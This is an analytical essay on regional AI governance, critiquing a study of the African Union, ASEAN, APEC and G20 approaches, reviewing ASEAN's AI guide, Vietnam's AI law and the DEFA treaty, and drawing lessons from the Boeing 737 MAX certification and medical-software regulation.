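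Most of the quotations express intentions. The African Union promises to "work towards reducing biases", and the G20's passage on training data comes from a declaration by its culture ministers. Turobov and colleagues write that ASEAN "mandates" safeguards and disclosure, but the guide they quote is voluntary.

Researchers could test equivalence for a particular use of AI. Suppose lenders in Lima, Manila and Nairobi all use software to score loan applicants. A research team could compare the scores of men and women with the same repayment records, before and after each country's rules took effect. If the gap between men's and women's scores shrank by similar amounts in all three countries, there would be a good case that the three sets of rules were equivalent, at least for loans. APEC's documents mention a real case in which Amazon abandoned a recruiting system after its results showed that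 it was not rating candidates in a gender-neutral way.

The tools in the table also serve different purposes. Varied training data can reduce bias while developers build a model, and a trial can expose remaining bias before the product reaches the public. A regulator would normally want both, but calling them equivalent could encourage governments to use only one.

The comparison is weakest on transparency. Only ASEAN's quotation concerns telling people about AI. In the other quotations, the African Union calls for ethical, safe AI in keeping with African culture, and the G20 endorses a human-centred approach. Turobov claims in a 2026 essay that all four approaches let the people affected by an AI decision examine, contest and correct it. But telling loan applicants that software helped to reject their application doesn't explain the rejection or give them a way to appeal.

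### Opposed policies on data

Turobov and colleagues describe the African Union and ASEAN as favoring data sovereignty, the view that a state should control data that people generate on its territory or send through its networks. The worry is that foreign companies will collect data about Africans or Southeast Asians, use it to train AI, and sell the products back to them. APEC and the G20 want data to cross borders freely, because companies can build better products with larger and more varied datasets.

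The researchers accept that nobody could merge these policies into a single framework, but they call them functionally equivalent because each suits its members' economic position. That is too loose a use of the term, because the two policies have opposite aims. A tariff and a free-trade agreement may each suit the country that adopts it, but they affect imports differently.

The division is also less clear than the study suggests. The African Union quotation defines data sovereignty, which by itself doesn't commit the organisation to the idea. ASEAN's main quotation is about developing language models for local cultures and doesn't mention who should control the data. In its roadmap for responsible AI, ASEAN (2025) plans "secure and trusted data-sharing platforms" to help AI systems work together. Indonesia belongs to ASEAN, APEC and the G20, which puts it on both sides of the supposed divide.

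Turobov and colleagues suggest a practical form of cooperation that does not depend on equivalence. Governments whose policies remain opposed could build "data bridges" for particular purposes, such as sharing weather records for climate research or health data during a pandemic, and keep control of all their other data.

### Dividing the work

The study recommends "lead-partner" cooperation in several sectors. The forum with the most experience would develop standards, and the others would adapt them to local conditions. This could save small administrations a lot of duplicated effort, and it fits Elinor Ostrom's findings on shared crime laboratories.

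Turobov and colleagues choose the lead forums on thin evidence. They suggest the African Union and ASEAN for agriculture, citing an African Union document about how drones can help farmers and an ASEAN reference to AI on hog farms in one Thai province. APEC would lead on health care because of a case study in which hospital software detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, with 96 percent accuracy. One product's accuracy doesn't show that APEC has better rules for medical AI than anyone else. ASEAN would lead on cybersecurity, mainly because of a speech by its secretary-general.

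Turobov and colleagues argue that all four forums could cooperate immediately on climate and education. They prefer these areas because the benefits are clear and there is little rivalry, although they add that this holds only "until some countries decide it's a 'hoax'". They did not choose them by number of mentions, since gender equality received 91 across the four forums and climate policy only 86. They expect success in easy areas to create trust that governments can later use in harder ones. This may happen, but none of their examples shows a joint project on floods or literacy leading to an agreement about dangerous AI.

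The pandemic is Turobov and colleagues' main evidence that practical problems can speed up governance. Official documents before 2020 mostly discussed AI's potential. During COVID-19, governments and hospitals quickly began using AI, for instance to predict which patients would develop severe lung damage. Strategies and working groups followed in 2023 and 2024, and Turobov and colleagues interpret them as turning the pandemic's lessons into permanent policy.

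OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a simpler explanation for part of that timing, since governments around the world began to write AI policy soon afterwards. ASEAN's ministers welcomed a proposal for a working group on AI governance in 2023, and its first tasks included generative AI. The pandemic may well have made officials more familiar with AI, but none of the study's quotations link a specific rule to it.

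Turobov and colleagues also claim that the forums gain power as hosts. They believe that ASEAN, by dealing with everyone, makes the great powers engage on its terms. In October 2024 ASEAN agreed to work with the United States on compatible approaches to AI governance, took note of China's proposals, and supported cooperation with India on skills and infrastructure. The joint statements show that ASEAN kept its options open, but not that Washington or Beijing made any concessions.

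The study treats even the US boycott of the 2025 G20 summit in South Africa as a sign of the G20's value, because the remaining members kept working on technical matters. If both attendance and absence count in the G20's favour, no event could count against it. The summit did have a concrete result, as leaders welcomed a voluntary initiative to improve Africa's access to computing power, skilled people and data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 leaders adopted declaration in South Africa summit*. APEC has also remained active. Its ministers for digital affairs and AI met for the first time in August 2025, according to *APEC Digital & AI Ministerial Meeting* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *APEC member economies issued statement on Promoting Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that APEC members issued a joint statement on AI in July 2026. Forums that include rival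 powers can clearly keep talking and sometimes agree on voluntary projects.

### Four objections

Turobov and colleagues anticipate the objection that pluralism is just fragmentation. They reply that plural systems can translate between their different languages, whereas fragmented ones cannot communicate. The distinction is reasonable, but it holds in practice only if someone has built the means to translate. Their paper gives no example of one forum's members accepting another forum's tool in place of their own. It recommends that diplomats begin to map equivalent rules systematically, which suggests that most of the work remains to be done.

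The data policies they analyse would count as fragmentation under this definition, since they say the two are irreconcilable. They also concede that forums which each solve their own problems may end up with incompatible rules. CFR, which also defends variety, accepts that the rules are incompatible. Large companies may be able to cope with incompatible rules. Pragmatic pluralism should work best for developing countries, but Uribe Terán (2025) argues in *The AI Race*, a paper for the South Centre, a research organisation of those countries, that diverging rules create significant challenges for them.

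Turobov and colleagues argue that training and shared expertise are a way of enforcing rules, in response to the next objection, that the forums cannot enforce anything. A government without qualified staff cannot carry out complex safety checks, whatever penalties it faces. They also point out that ASEAN's micro-enterprises, many of them informal, employ about 117 million people, more than formal businesses do. Rules that work through employers and compliance departments will miss most of these workers, so governments may have to regulate the AI tools instead.

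This is their best reply, because lack of capacity does prevent enforcement in many places. But it only applies to governments and companies that are willing to comply. An expert inspector with no legal power to access a model or stop its release depends on the developer's consent. Some of the study's examples don't concern regulators. ASEAN's literacy campaign is for young people, teachers and parents, who may become better-informed users but will not audit frontier models.

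Turobov and colleagues write that combining rules with training can lead to more compliance than strict laws that exist only on paper. They give no compliance figures, and Adams and colleagues, in their index, found evidence of implementation less often in the Global South than in the Global North. In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025) acknowledges that the African Union announced its AI strategy before it had the material conditions to sustain it. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* recommends backing such regional frameworks with national commitments and strong state institutions.

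Outsiders who offer help can also have interests of their own. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) describes how China and the United States compete for influence in Africa and support AI capacity there in different ways. A regulator who learned to assess AI from one of these countries might find it harder to judge that country's companies impartially.

Turobov and colleagues say the forums compete to offer skilled workers, infrastructure and good governance. They treat this as evidence against the race to the bottom that some critics expect, in which governments weaken their rules to attract companies. Companies care about more than the cost of compliance. A bank that wants customers in Jakarta, for example, will not move to a country without customers just because its rules are lax.

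The evidence for this reply consists of official aspirations, such as the African Union's commitment to responsible AI and APEC's belief that responsible use will raise productivity. Regional forums rarely regulate companies directly, so a race to the bottom would take place among their members. One ASEAN country could weaken its law to attract developers while ASEAN's guide stayed the same. To detect such a race, researchers would have to compare national laws over time and find out why companies moved. Even if they found that standards were high on average, that would be little reassurance where everyone's safety depends on the country with the weakest safeguards.

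The last objection is that the EU has real powers, so nobody should settle for weaker alternatives. Turobov and colleagues respond that European influence has limits. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, the European Commission can issue an "adequacy decision", which lets personal data flow to a country whose protections it considers good enough. The researchers count only 16 such decisions, covering 25 countries, after seven years. They think governments are more likely to carry out rules they helped write.

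Participation probably increases commitment, but adequacy decisions are a poor measure of influence. A country can copy much of the GDPR without getting an adequacy decision, as Thailand did with its 2019 data protection law. The study's own sources contain another example of European influence. In 2021, after the European Commission proposed its AI regulation, an APEC document suggested that a similar effort could begin in the Asia-Pacific region.

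Turobov and colleagues also say that the EU can enforce the AI Act abroad only through exclusion from its market. The Act provides for fines too, and exclusion from such a large market is a serious threat. Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* points out that regulatory influence tends to follow market size and control of infrastructure. By that standard, hosting meetings gives ASEAN and the African Union much less power than the EU has over a company that wants European customers.

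Finally, the study recommends that the EU stop asking whether foreign laws are identical to its own and ask instead whether they achieve the same outcome. The EU's highest court already rejected the identical-law test in 2015, when it ruled that a foreign country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" but that the country may provide it by different means. A demand for identical laws therefore cannot alone explain why the EU has made so few adequacy decisions. Judging equivalence is itself slow, because the Commission has to examine how another country's regulators and courts protect people in practice.

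## AI rules in Southeast Asia and Africa

ASEAN and the African Union each have a region-wide AI policy, but neither policy is law. ASEAN wrote its main document for companies that build or use AI. The African Union wrote its plan for governments that want more AI and more control over it.

### What ASEAN asks of a company

ASEAN's *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) gives voluntary advice on non-military uses of "traditional" AI, roughly the kind that classifies, predicts or recommends. *From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024) describes the ASEAN guide as a practical guide for organisations more than a policy playbook for governments, though the ASEAN guide does include some recommendations for governments.

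Suppose a hospital group in Jakarta wants software that predicts which patients will have a cardiac arrest. Under the guide, the group should first decide who is responsible for the system, and it may set up a committee of people from medicine, law, technology and ethics to oversee its AI projects. A small clinic could skip the committee and concentrate on the risks of the software itself.

Before collecting any data, the hospital should estimate how likely the software is to harm someone, how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect. The answers determine how much human control the system needs. A program that recommends products in an online shop can usually run by itself. Medium-risk software needs a person who either makes the decisions or supervises and can step in. The cardiac software would almost certainly be high-risk, because a missed warning could kill a patient.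 It should therefore only make recommendations and leave the decision to a doctor.

ASEAN recognises that human control has limits. Nobody could approve every order in high-speed financial trading. A doctor who has seen AI software get hundreds of cases right may start approving its output out of habit and miss an error.

The hospital should then check that the patient records used to train the software resemble the patients it will treat. If most of the records came from men, the software might miss warning signs in women. The hospital should test the software on different groups of patients, and repeat the tests after release in case the patients change. It should disclose that it uses AI and tell doctors which factors, such as age or blood pressure, most influenced a prediction.

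This is sensible advice, but the hospital rates its own risk and nobody checks the rating. A company that wanted to avoid paying for a doctor's review could call its system medium-risk without breaking any ASEAN rule.

There is little evidence that ASEAN's guide has changed what companies do. It includes examples of good practice, such as the Aboitiz Group, a Philippine conglomerate whose management committee must vet decisions about AI. Another example is Singapore's government, which requires teams that build their own language-model products to get approval before outsiders test a product and again before its full release. These examples show that the advice is workable, but they describe what the organisations were already doing when ASEAN published the guide.

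The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* suggests testing instead how closely member states draw on the guide in their national strategies. Even that would measure only the guide's influence on other documents. To see whether the guide changed conduct, researchers could ask a sample of hospitals or banks for the risk assessments they made before and after February 2024.

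The existing regional surveys are about education. Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026) reports that almost 90 percent of students in Vietnam used generative AI, but only about a quarter had received formal training in AI. The ASEAN Foundation, which ran the research with support from Google's charitable arm, concluded that AI use was growing faster than the region's ability to guide it. The foundation's training programme has reached 5 million people, a figure the Cambridge researchers cite as evidence of capacity-building, but it has trained only about 100,000 learners in AI, or 2 percent of that number.

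### Vietnam's law

ASEAN's members are free to go further than the guide, and Vietnam has done so. Its National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. Like the guide, the law sorts systems by risk, but it legally requires providers to classify their systems. Providers of high-risk systems must also show that those systems meet the state's requirements before anyone uses them. Foreign companies that supply AI in Vietnam have to comply too.

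Vietnam's risk levels resemble ASEAN's, but they also resemble those in the EU's AI Act, so Vietnam may not have taken them from ASEAN. It is too early to judge the full effect of Vietnam's law, because systems for health, education and finance that were already in use have until September 2027 to comply.

Singapore has relied mainly on voluntary frameworks and testing tools. A company that sells the cardiac software in both countries would therefore face AI-specific legal duties in Vietnam but mostly guidance in Singapore, although medical-device rules could apply in either place. Pragmatic pluralists defend this kind of variety. Their case would be stronger if the Vietnamese regulator could use test results from Singapore, but the guide doesn't require either government to accept the other's evidence.

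### Severe risks are for "future consideration"

In January 2025, ASEAN members' digital ministers approved the guide's extension to generative AI, along with a roadmap for responsible AI (Kao, 2025, *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*). The *Expanded ASEAN Guide* (ASEAN, 2025) is written for regional policymakers and covers nine subjects, including data, incident reporting, testing and safety research.

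Most of the recommendations are things for ASEAN "to explore". For example, it could hold forums on how to divide responsibility among a model's developer, the cloud provider and the business that uses the model. It could also agree on a list of what developers should disclose about their models, much as food labels list ingredients. A common list could be valuable because a hospital that buys a model from abroad has few other ways to learn how the developer tested it.

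The guide discusses severe risks on a single page. ASEAN mentions that AI could help people make biological and other weapons or carry out cyberattacks, that humans might lose control of it, and that future systems could pursue goals that harm people. It lists these risks under "future consideration", partly because they were "not widespread in ASEAN at this time". That is a poor reason to wait, because a pandemic that starts anywhere can spread to ASEAN countries.

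ASEAN also reported a broad consensus that AI at the time could not escape human control, but this assessment soon became outdated. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) reports that by February 2026 scientists were warning of growing real-world evidence for severe risks, from cyberattacks to the development of biological weapons.

A different group of ministers handles military AI. In February 2025, ASEAN's defence ministers committed to human control over the use of force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted joint statement on cooperation*. They also promised joint research and training.

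### A safety network that is still being built

The ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) is the body most likely to address severe risks. In October 2025, ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration to create it. Under the declaration, the network will share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards (CADE, *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*). Participation is voluntary, and the network's outputs will not bind members.

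Malaysia proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network and will host its permanent secretariat, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025). The network is meant to support two existing groups of officials, one on general digital policy and one on AI governance. The declaration left ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it.

Progress since then has been slow. The digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026 and confirmed that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Six months later, and nine months after the leaders' decision, the network still did not formally exist, and ASEAN's secretary-general told a conference in China that it would be "formally established within this year" (ASEAN's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue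 on Global AI Governance* (2026)). The feasibility study and consultations had already taken up much of 2025.

The region's governments have put more political effort into spreading AI. At their May 2026 summit, ASEAN leaders welcomed a Philippine proposal for a hub to help small firms use it, as GMA News' *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs* (2026) reports. Singapore, which takes over as chair in 2027, plans to build on that work and make it easier for companies to move data across borders (Baharudin, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, 2026). President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines said in October 2026 that when his country became chair, he found ASEAN had not discussed AI enough, according to VOV's *Hiệp định DEFA sẽ định hướng ASEAN tuân thủ chung về AI* (2026).

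### A binding treaty with a soft chapter on AI

ASEAN can make binding rules when its members want them. On 14 November 2026 they signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), ASEAN's first standalone treaty on the digital economy, after negotiations that began in September 2023. The agreement sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, according to The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*.

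The treaty is due to take effect on 13 May 2027, 180 days after signing. Before the signing, a Philippine official told BusinessWorld that each country would have to approve the agreement under its own procedures, which in the Philippines include ratification.

DEFA is a binding treaty, but its obligations on AI are probably very mild. ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) put AI under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", where the aim was to set up ways for regulators to work together. Allan Gepty, a Philippine trade undersecretary, said in September 2026 that ASEAN's agreements on AI usually concern technical cooperation, such as training workers. The members would negotiate specific programmes only once DEFA was in effect (SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026)). If that description holds, DEFA will commit governments to talk about AI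 but will not require any developer to make a model safer.

The treaty's provisions on source code could matter more. CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* lists source code protection among the subjects the treaty covers. Trade agreements with such a clause typically stop governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of entering their market, often with exceptions for investigations. If the exception is narrow, regulators could find it harder to examine a risky AI system.

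DEFA also complicates the Cambridge study's claim that ASEAN favours state control of data. ASEAN members have now agreed that data should be able to cross their borders, with exceptions for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. How freely data moves will depend on how often governments use the exceptions.

Members that are ready can start a project under DEFA, and others can join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, praised this arrangement because the group doesn't have to move at the pace of its slowest member. It makes sense for digital payments, since Singapore and Thailand can benefit from linking their systems even if Laos waits. It would work much less well for controls on a model that could help someone make a weapon, because a user could get the model through any country that had not yet joined.

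### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's Executive Council, made up mainly of foreign ministers, endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy has two phases between 2025 and 2030. The first is for setting up governance, helping members write national strategies and raising money, and the second is mainly for carrying out projects. A hospital in Nairobi could learn from the strategy what the Union wants Kenya's government to do, but would find nothing like ASEAN's instructions on when a doctor should review an AI system's prediction.

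Members do not have to carry out the African Union's AI strategy. The Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data is binding, but only on the states that have ratified it. It affects some uses of AI by restricting important decisions about people that rely solely on automated processing. The Union adopted the convention in 2014, but it did not take effect until 2023, after ChatGPT's release, because 15 of the 55 members had to ratify it first.

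Lack of money is a bigger obstacle for the African Union than for ASEAN's richer members, and foreign partners pay for much of the Union's programme work. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a proposed Africa AI Fund, which aims to raise $60 billion from public, private and charitable sources.

Some of the effort goes into Africa's own technology. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes an "AI factory" initiative that develops models in African languages and prices its services in local currencies. Local-currency pricing matters to small companies that earn shillings or naira and would otherwise have to pay for computing in dollars.

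By the end of 2025, more than a dozen of the African Union's members had national AI strategies, but none had a comprehensive AI law in force. Mauritius (2018), Egypt (2021) and Rwanda (2023) published their strategies before the continental one, which may have encouraged later strategies such as Kenya's in 2025. As with ASEAN's guide, a new national document would be only the first sign of influence. It may not be implemented, since Adams and colleagues found a low rate of implementation in the Global South.

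The strategy calls for technical standards to make AI safe and secure, though it focuses mostly on harms such as bias, lost jobs, disinformation and damage to African cultures. These are reasonable priorities for governments whose citizens already face these harms. But the strategy has no procedure for deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release, and the African Union would have no power to enforce such a decision.

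### Progress while global talks stall

Supporters of regional governance argue that it can advance when global negotiations do not. In Diplomatic Courier in April 2026, Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise argued that years of global talks had produced principles but few enforceable rules, and that the AI summit in India that February had added more voluntary commitments. She thinks regional bodies such as ASEAN are better at building trust and reducing the cost of compliance. A small company could plan for one large market instead of several small ones.

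Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* goes further and describes regional blocs as moving fast enough to make rules stick. DEFA partly supports this, since eleven governments with very different economies agreed on a binding text in a little over three years, which is quick for a treaty that broad. On AI, however, ASEAN has produced two voluntary guides and a declaration, so it has few rules that could stick.

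Tomar wants regional governance to focus more on creating markets than on imposing constraints. Her argument therefore works well for common paperwork or data rules, where every government can expect to gain, but less well for safety rules, which may require a government to forbid something profitable.

A common objection to regional rules is that most regions do not build the most advanced AI. Chatham House points out that many countries depend on technology they neither develop nor fully control, since chips and computing power are concentrated in the United States and China. Indonesia, for example, can decide whether a hospital may use a foreign model, but it has much less say over what the developer trained the model on or whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities before release.

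This reply is mostly right about frontier models, but it underestimates what regions can do. They can build smaller models of their own. AI Singapore's SEA-LION models use far more Southeast Asian material than leading foreign models do, and they support eleven languages, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. Thailand and Vietnam have similar projects. Governments that fund these projects can set safety conditions for them directly.

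ASEAN governments can also act together as customers. If all eleven refused to buy a model without the same set of test results, its developer would have a good reason to provide the results, especially if it could use the same documents in every country. ASEAN's idea of a common disclosure list could become the basis for such a policy, but members would have to make the list a condition of purchase. Even then, they could only refuse to buy a dangerous model, not stop its developer from training it or selling it elsewhere.

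Singapore, one of ASEAN's most technically capable members, appears to think regional action is not enough. In September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that countries needed common rules and testing standards, and possibly a new international institution to manage the risks of AI (CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026)).

Regions could still prepare for accidents and attacks they cannot prevent. Chatham House warns that a global AI crisis may come before effective international governance, and urges supporters of governance to have plans ready. If AI-assisted malware disabled hospitals in Manila, a quick warning could help hospitals in Bangkok protect themselves. Neither country would need its own frontier developer to send or receive that warning. ASEAN's safety network could run such a warning system, but its published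 functions are mainly research, training and advice.

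## Regulators that accept each other's approvals: aircraft and medical software

Aviation regulators have relied on each other's work for decades. An airliner designed in one country flies in most others, and repeating every test in every country would be very expensive. Medical-device regulators share less, but they have more experience with AI. The two sectors show how mutual recognition works and how it can go wrong.

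### How an aircraft gets its approvals

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. ICAO sets common minimum standards for aviation but does not certify aircraft. Under the convention, a country must recognise another's airworthiness certificate if the other country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. A government that departs from a standard must tell ICAO how its rules differ.

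One authority takes the lead on each design. The United States is the "state of design" for Boeing, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines Boeing's aircraft first. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same for Airbus on behalf of EU countries. The lead authority also has to deal with design defects as long as the aircraft is in service.

The United States and the EU have gone well beyond ICAO's minimum. Under the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community*, which took effect in 2011, each side accepts the other's findings that a product complies with the rules, but neither has to accept the other's rules. For example, the EU can set a requirement for American aircraft that the United States does not, and still let the FAA check that the aircraft meet it.

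The treaty's first annex, in the FAA's *Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, determines how much the second authority checks. The second authority accepts most parts and repair designs without issuing its own approval. A whole aircraft needs "validation", in which the second authority reviews the first one's work and then issues its own certificate. It must rely on the first authority's tests as far as practicable. The amended annex allows it eight working hours on a simple ("Basic") aircraft certificate and, on a more complicated project, at most 25 percent of the work its own full certification would involve.

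These limits save manufacturers time and fees, but they make the choice of what to check very important. A second authority that repeated a random quarter of the work would find only about a quarter of the first authority's mistakes.

The treaty also covers delegation, in which an authority lets qualified people outside government, including a manufacturer's own engineers, make some findings on its behalf. Europe gives those findings the same validity as the FAA's own. EASA may therefore be relying on a Boeing employee's judgement when it accepts an American finding about a Boeing aircraft.

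### What the FAA and EASA missed

In 2012 Boeing applied to both authorities to certify the 737 MAX, a version of its 1960s airliner with larger, more efficient engines. The aircraft did not handle as the rules required in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, so a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly when nothing was wrong.

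The FAA later asked experts from nine foreign authorities and NASA to join its own staff in examining how it had certified the flight controls. Their findings appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had initially let Boeing's certification unit accept about 40 percent of the project's certification plans. It delegated more as the work went on, including the MCAS safety documents, which it had first kept for itself. By 2016 Boeing's engineers were responsible for 87 percent of the certification, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

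Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, to cover five families of Boeing airliners. The experts also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who made findings for the FAA.

The joint review did not oppose delegation, which most aviation authorities use to get enough expertise. Its main concern was that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to supervise the work. Boeing had designed the system for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and extended it to low speeds during the flight-test programme, but did not update the certification plans to match. Descriptions of MCAS were spread across several documents that went to separate groups within the FAA. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The joint review concluded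 that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

Boeing also assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS went wrong. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move only just over one degree in that time. But the four-second figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming, and the joint review found no studies to support it. The pilots in both crashes faced several alarms at once.

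EASA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, the same month as the FAA. EASA explained in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) that it had concentrated on the new features it knew about, such as the engines, the electronically controlled wing spoilers and the cockpit displays. It said that MCAS "was not adequately highlighted" to it as either new or critical.

That reasonably explains why EASA missed MCAS, but EASA also missed problems in areas it did examine. Its original review covered unreliable airspeed readings and the wiring rules. After the crashes, EASA found that the procedure for unreliable airspeed gave pilots too much to do, and that a fault in one bundle of wires could move the stabiliser without a command.

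A more thorough European review might still have failed, because both authorities used similar rules for updated versions of old aircraft. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer does not have to reassess parts of the design that a change does not affect. The joint review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. The rule worked for individual changes but did not adequately address how those changes interacted with each other and with pilots.

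### Two crashes and three days in March 2019

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for stopping unwanted stabiliser movements. EASA adopted the order the same day, so Europe relied on the FAA's response to the crash as well as its original certification of the aircraft.

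The FAA's Boeing office then reviewed its own work on MCAS. In a draft report of February 2019, it found that MCAS complied with the rules, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff concluded that the rules themselves needed repair. This also matters for mutual recognition, because a regulator that accepts another's finding of compliance learns only that the product meets the rules. EASA's later flight tests showed that the 737 MAX could fly and land safely without MCAS, which Boeing had added to satisfy a handling requirement and which made the aircraft more dangerous.

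On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

China grounded the aircraft on 11 March. A senior Chinese official said the country's regulator had asked Boeing and the FAA what they intended to do, but they "couldn't make up their minds", the South China Morning Post reported. The same day, the FAA told other countries that it had no data to justify action. Australia and Singapore soon followed China.

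Britain and then the EU joined them on 12 March. EASA acted because the technical evidence suggested that the two crashes had similar causes. One financial analyst told Fortune (2019) that the groundings were "almost a rebellion against the FAA". That evening the FAA's acting head repeated that there was "no basis" for grounding the aircraft.

Canada grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March, and the FAA followed at 3 p.m. that day. Boeing had shown officials that the two flights had followed similar paths. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, and MCAS works only when they are.

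None of the authorities had analysed the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorders by then. The FAA wanted evidence that the aircraft was unsafe before grounding the fleet, while China and Europe thought two similar crashes of a new model were reason enough.

China grounded the plane only two days before the United States did. Two crashes in 22 months of service suggest a roughly 1 percent chance of a third in those two days, so the early groundings probably did not save lives by themselves. They may have pressured the FAA, although its head of safety, Ali Bahrami, told the House committee's staff that the new data had persuaded him.

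The 737 MAX case supports one argument from each side of the debate about fragmentation. Because other regulators accepted the FAA's approval, an inadequate American review helped put a dangerous aircraft into service on several continents. But those regulators had kept the power to ground the aircraft, and they used it while the FAA still defended its approval. A single world authority with the FAA's standard of evidence would have kept the aircraft flying everywhere for longer.

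### Closer validation since the crashes

EASA then reviewed the 737 MAX's flight controls itself. About 20 of its experts worked on the aircraft for around 20 months, according to EASA (2020). The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021.

The European review led EASA to ban one kind of precision approach, because Boeing had not properly tested how sensor failures would affect it and EASA's own simulator tests were not fully reassuring. EASA also rejected Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice certain autopilot problems within half a second, and allowed them one second. Boeing agreed to develop a further improvement to the sensor system and install it on aircraft already in service.

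Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the 737 MAX until January 2023. Their regulator may have been more cautious, but China and the United States were also in a trade dispute. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a regulator is rejecting a foreign product for safety reasons or as a bargaining tactic.

Before the second crash, American and European authorities had been moving to reduce duplicated work. In September 2017 they signed new procedures to make more use of each other's expertise, as ISHN's *US, Europe update aviation safety agreement* reports. The 737 MAX had been approved six months earlier, so the new procedures cannot explain what EASA missed.

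Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, predicted in September 2019 that foreign authorities would want "a second opinion" on American approvals (AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019)). He later told the European Parliament that EASA had stopped reducing its involvement in projects approved by the FAA and would look more closely at Canadian and Brazilian aircraft too (Air Freight News' *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max sign off nears*). When EASA cleared the 737 MAX, Ky again promised a more independent role (AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021)).

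The procedures now in use took effect on 10 June 2025 (FAA, *US-EU Safety Agreement*). EASA has added system safety requirements to its list of safety topics that automatically take an American project out of the "Basic" class. This is a sensible response to the 737 MAX, since Boeing's analysis of MCAS failures was one of the main weaknesses. EASA now has its own reasons to examine a system even if nobody tells it that the system is new. Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company, reports that EASA is much more involved in flight controls and human factors on new Boeing aircraft such as the 777X.

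The United States has made changes too. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems like MCAS. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them, but two were still open in June 2026, more than five years later. One of those two was to update the Changed Product Rule, the rule behind the shared blind spot.

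### Shared evidence about medical software

Medical-device regulators have no worldwide equivalent of the Chicago Convention. They work together through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group whose members include the United States, the EU, China and Russia. The forum's documents become binding only if a member writes them into its own rules.

In 2013 the forum took its first step by defining "software as a medical device" as software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. A year later it proposed four risk categories, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the medical decision depends on the software. A program that diagnoses strokes from brain scans belongs in the highest category, because a wrong answer could quickly kill or disable a patient, while one that offers background information about a mild rash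 belongs in the lowest.

In January 2025 the forum published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, building on a set that American, Canadian and British regulators issued in 2021. One is that developers should keep test data separate from training data. If scans of the same patient appear in both, the model may recognise the patient instead of the disease and seem more accurate than it is. Another is that developers should test how well doctors perform with the software, because a good program can still mislead a busy doctor.

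The principles set no minimum accuracy, so two regulators could agree that a company had tested its stroke software properly and still disagree about whether missing 8 percent of strokes was acceptable. One might work in a country with plenty of specialists to check the scans, and the other in a country where the alternative to the software is no specialist.

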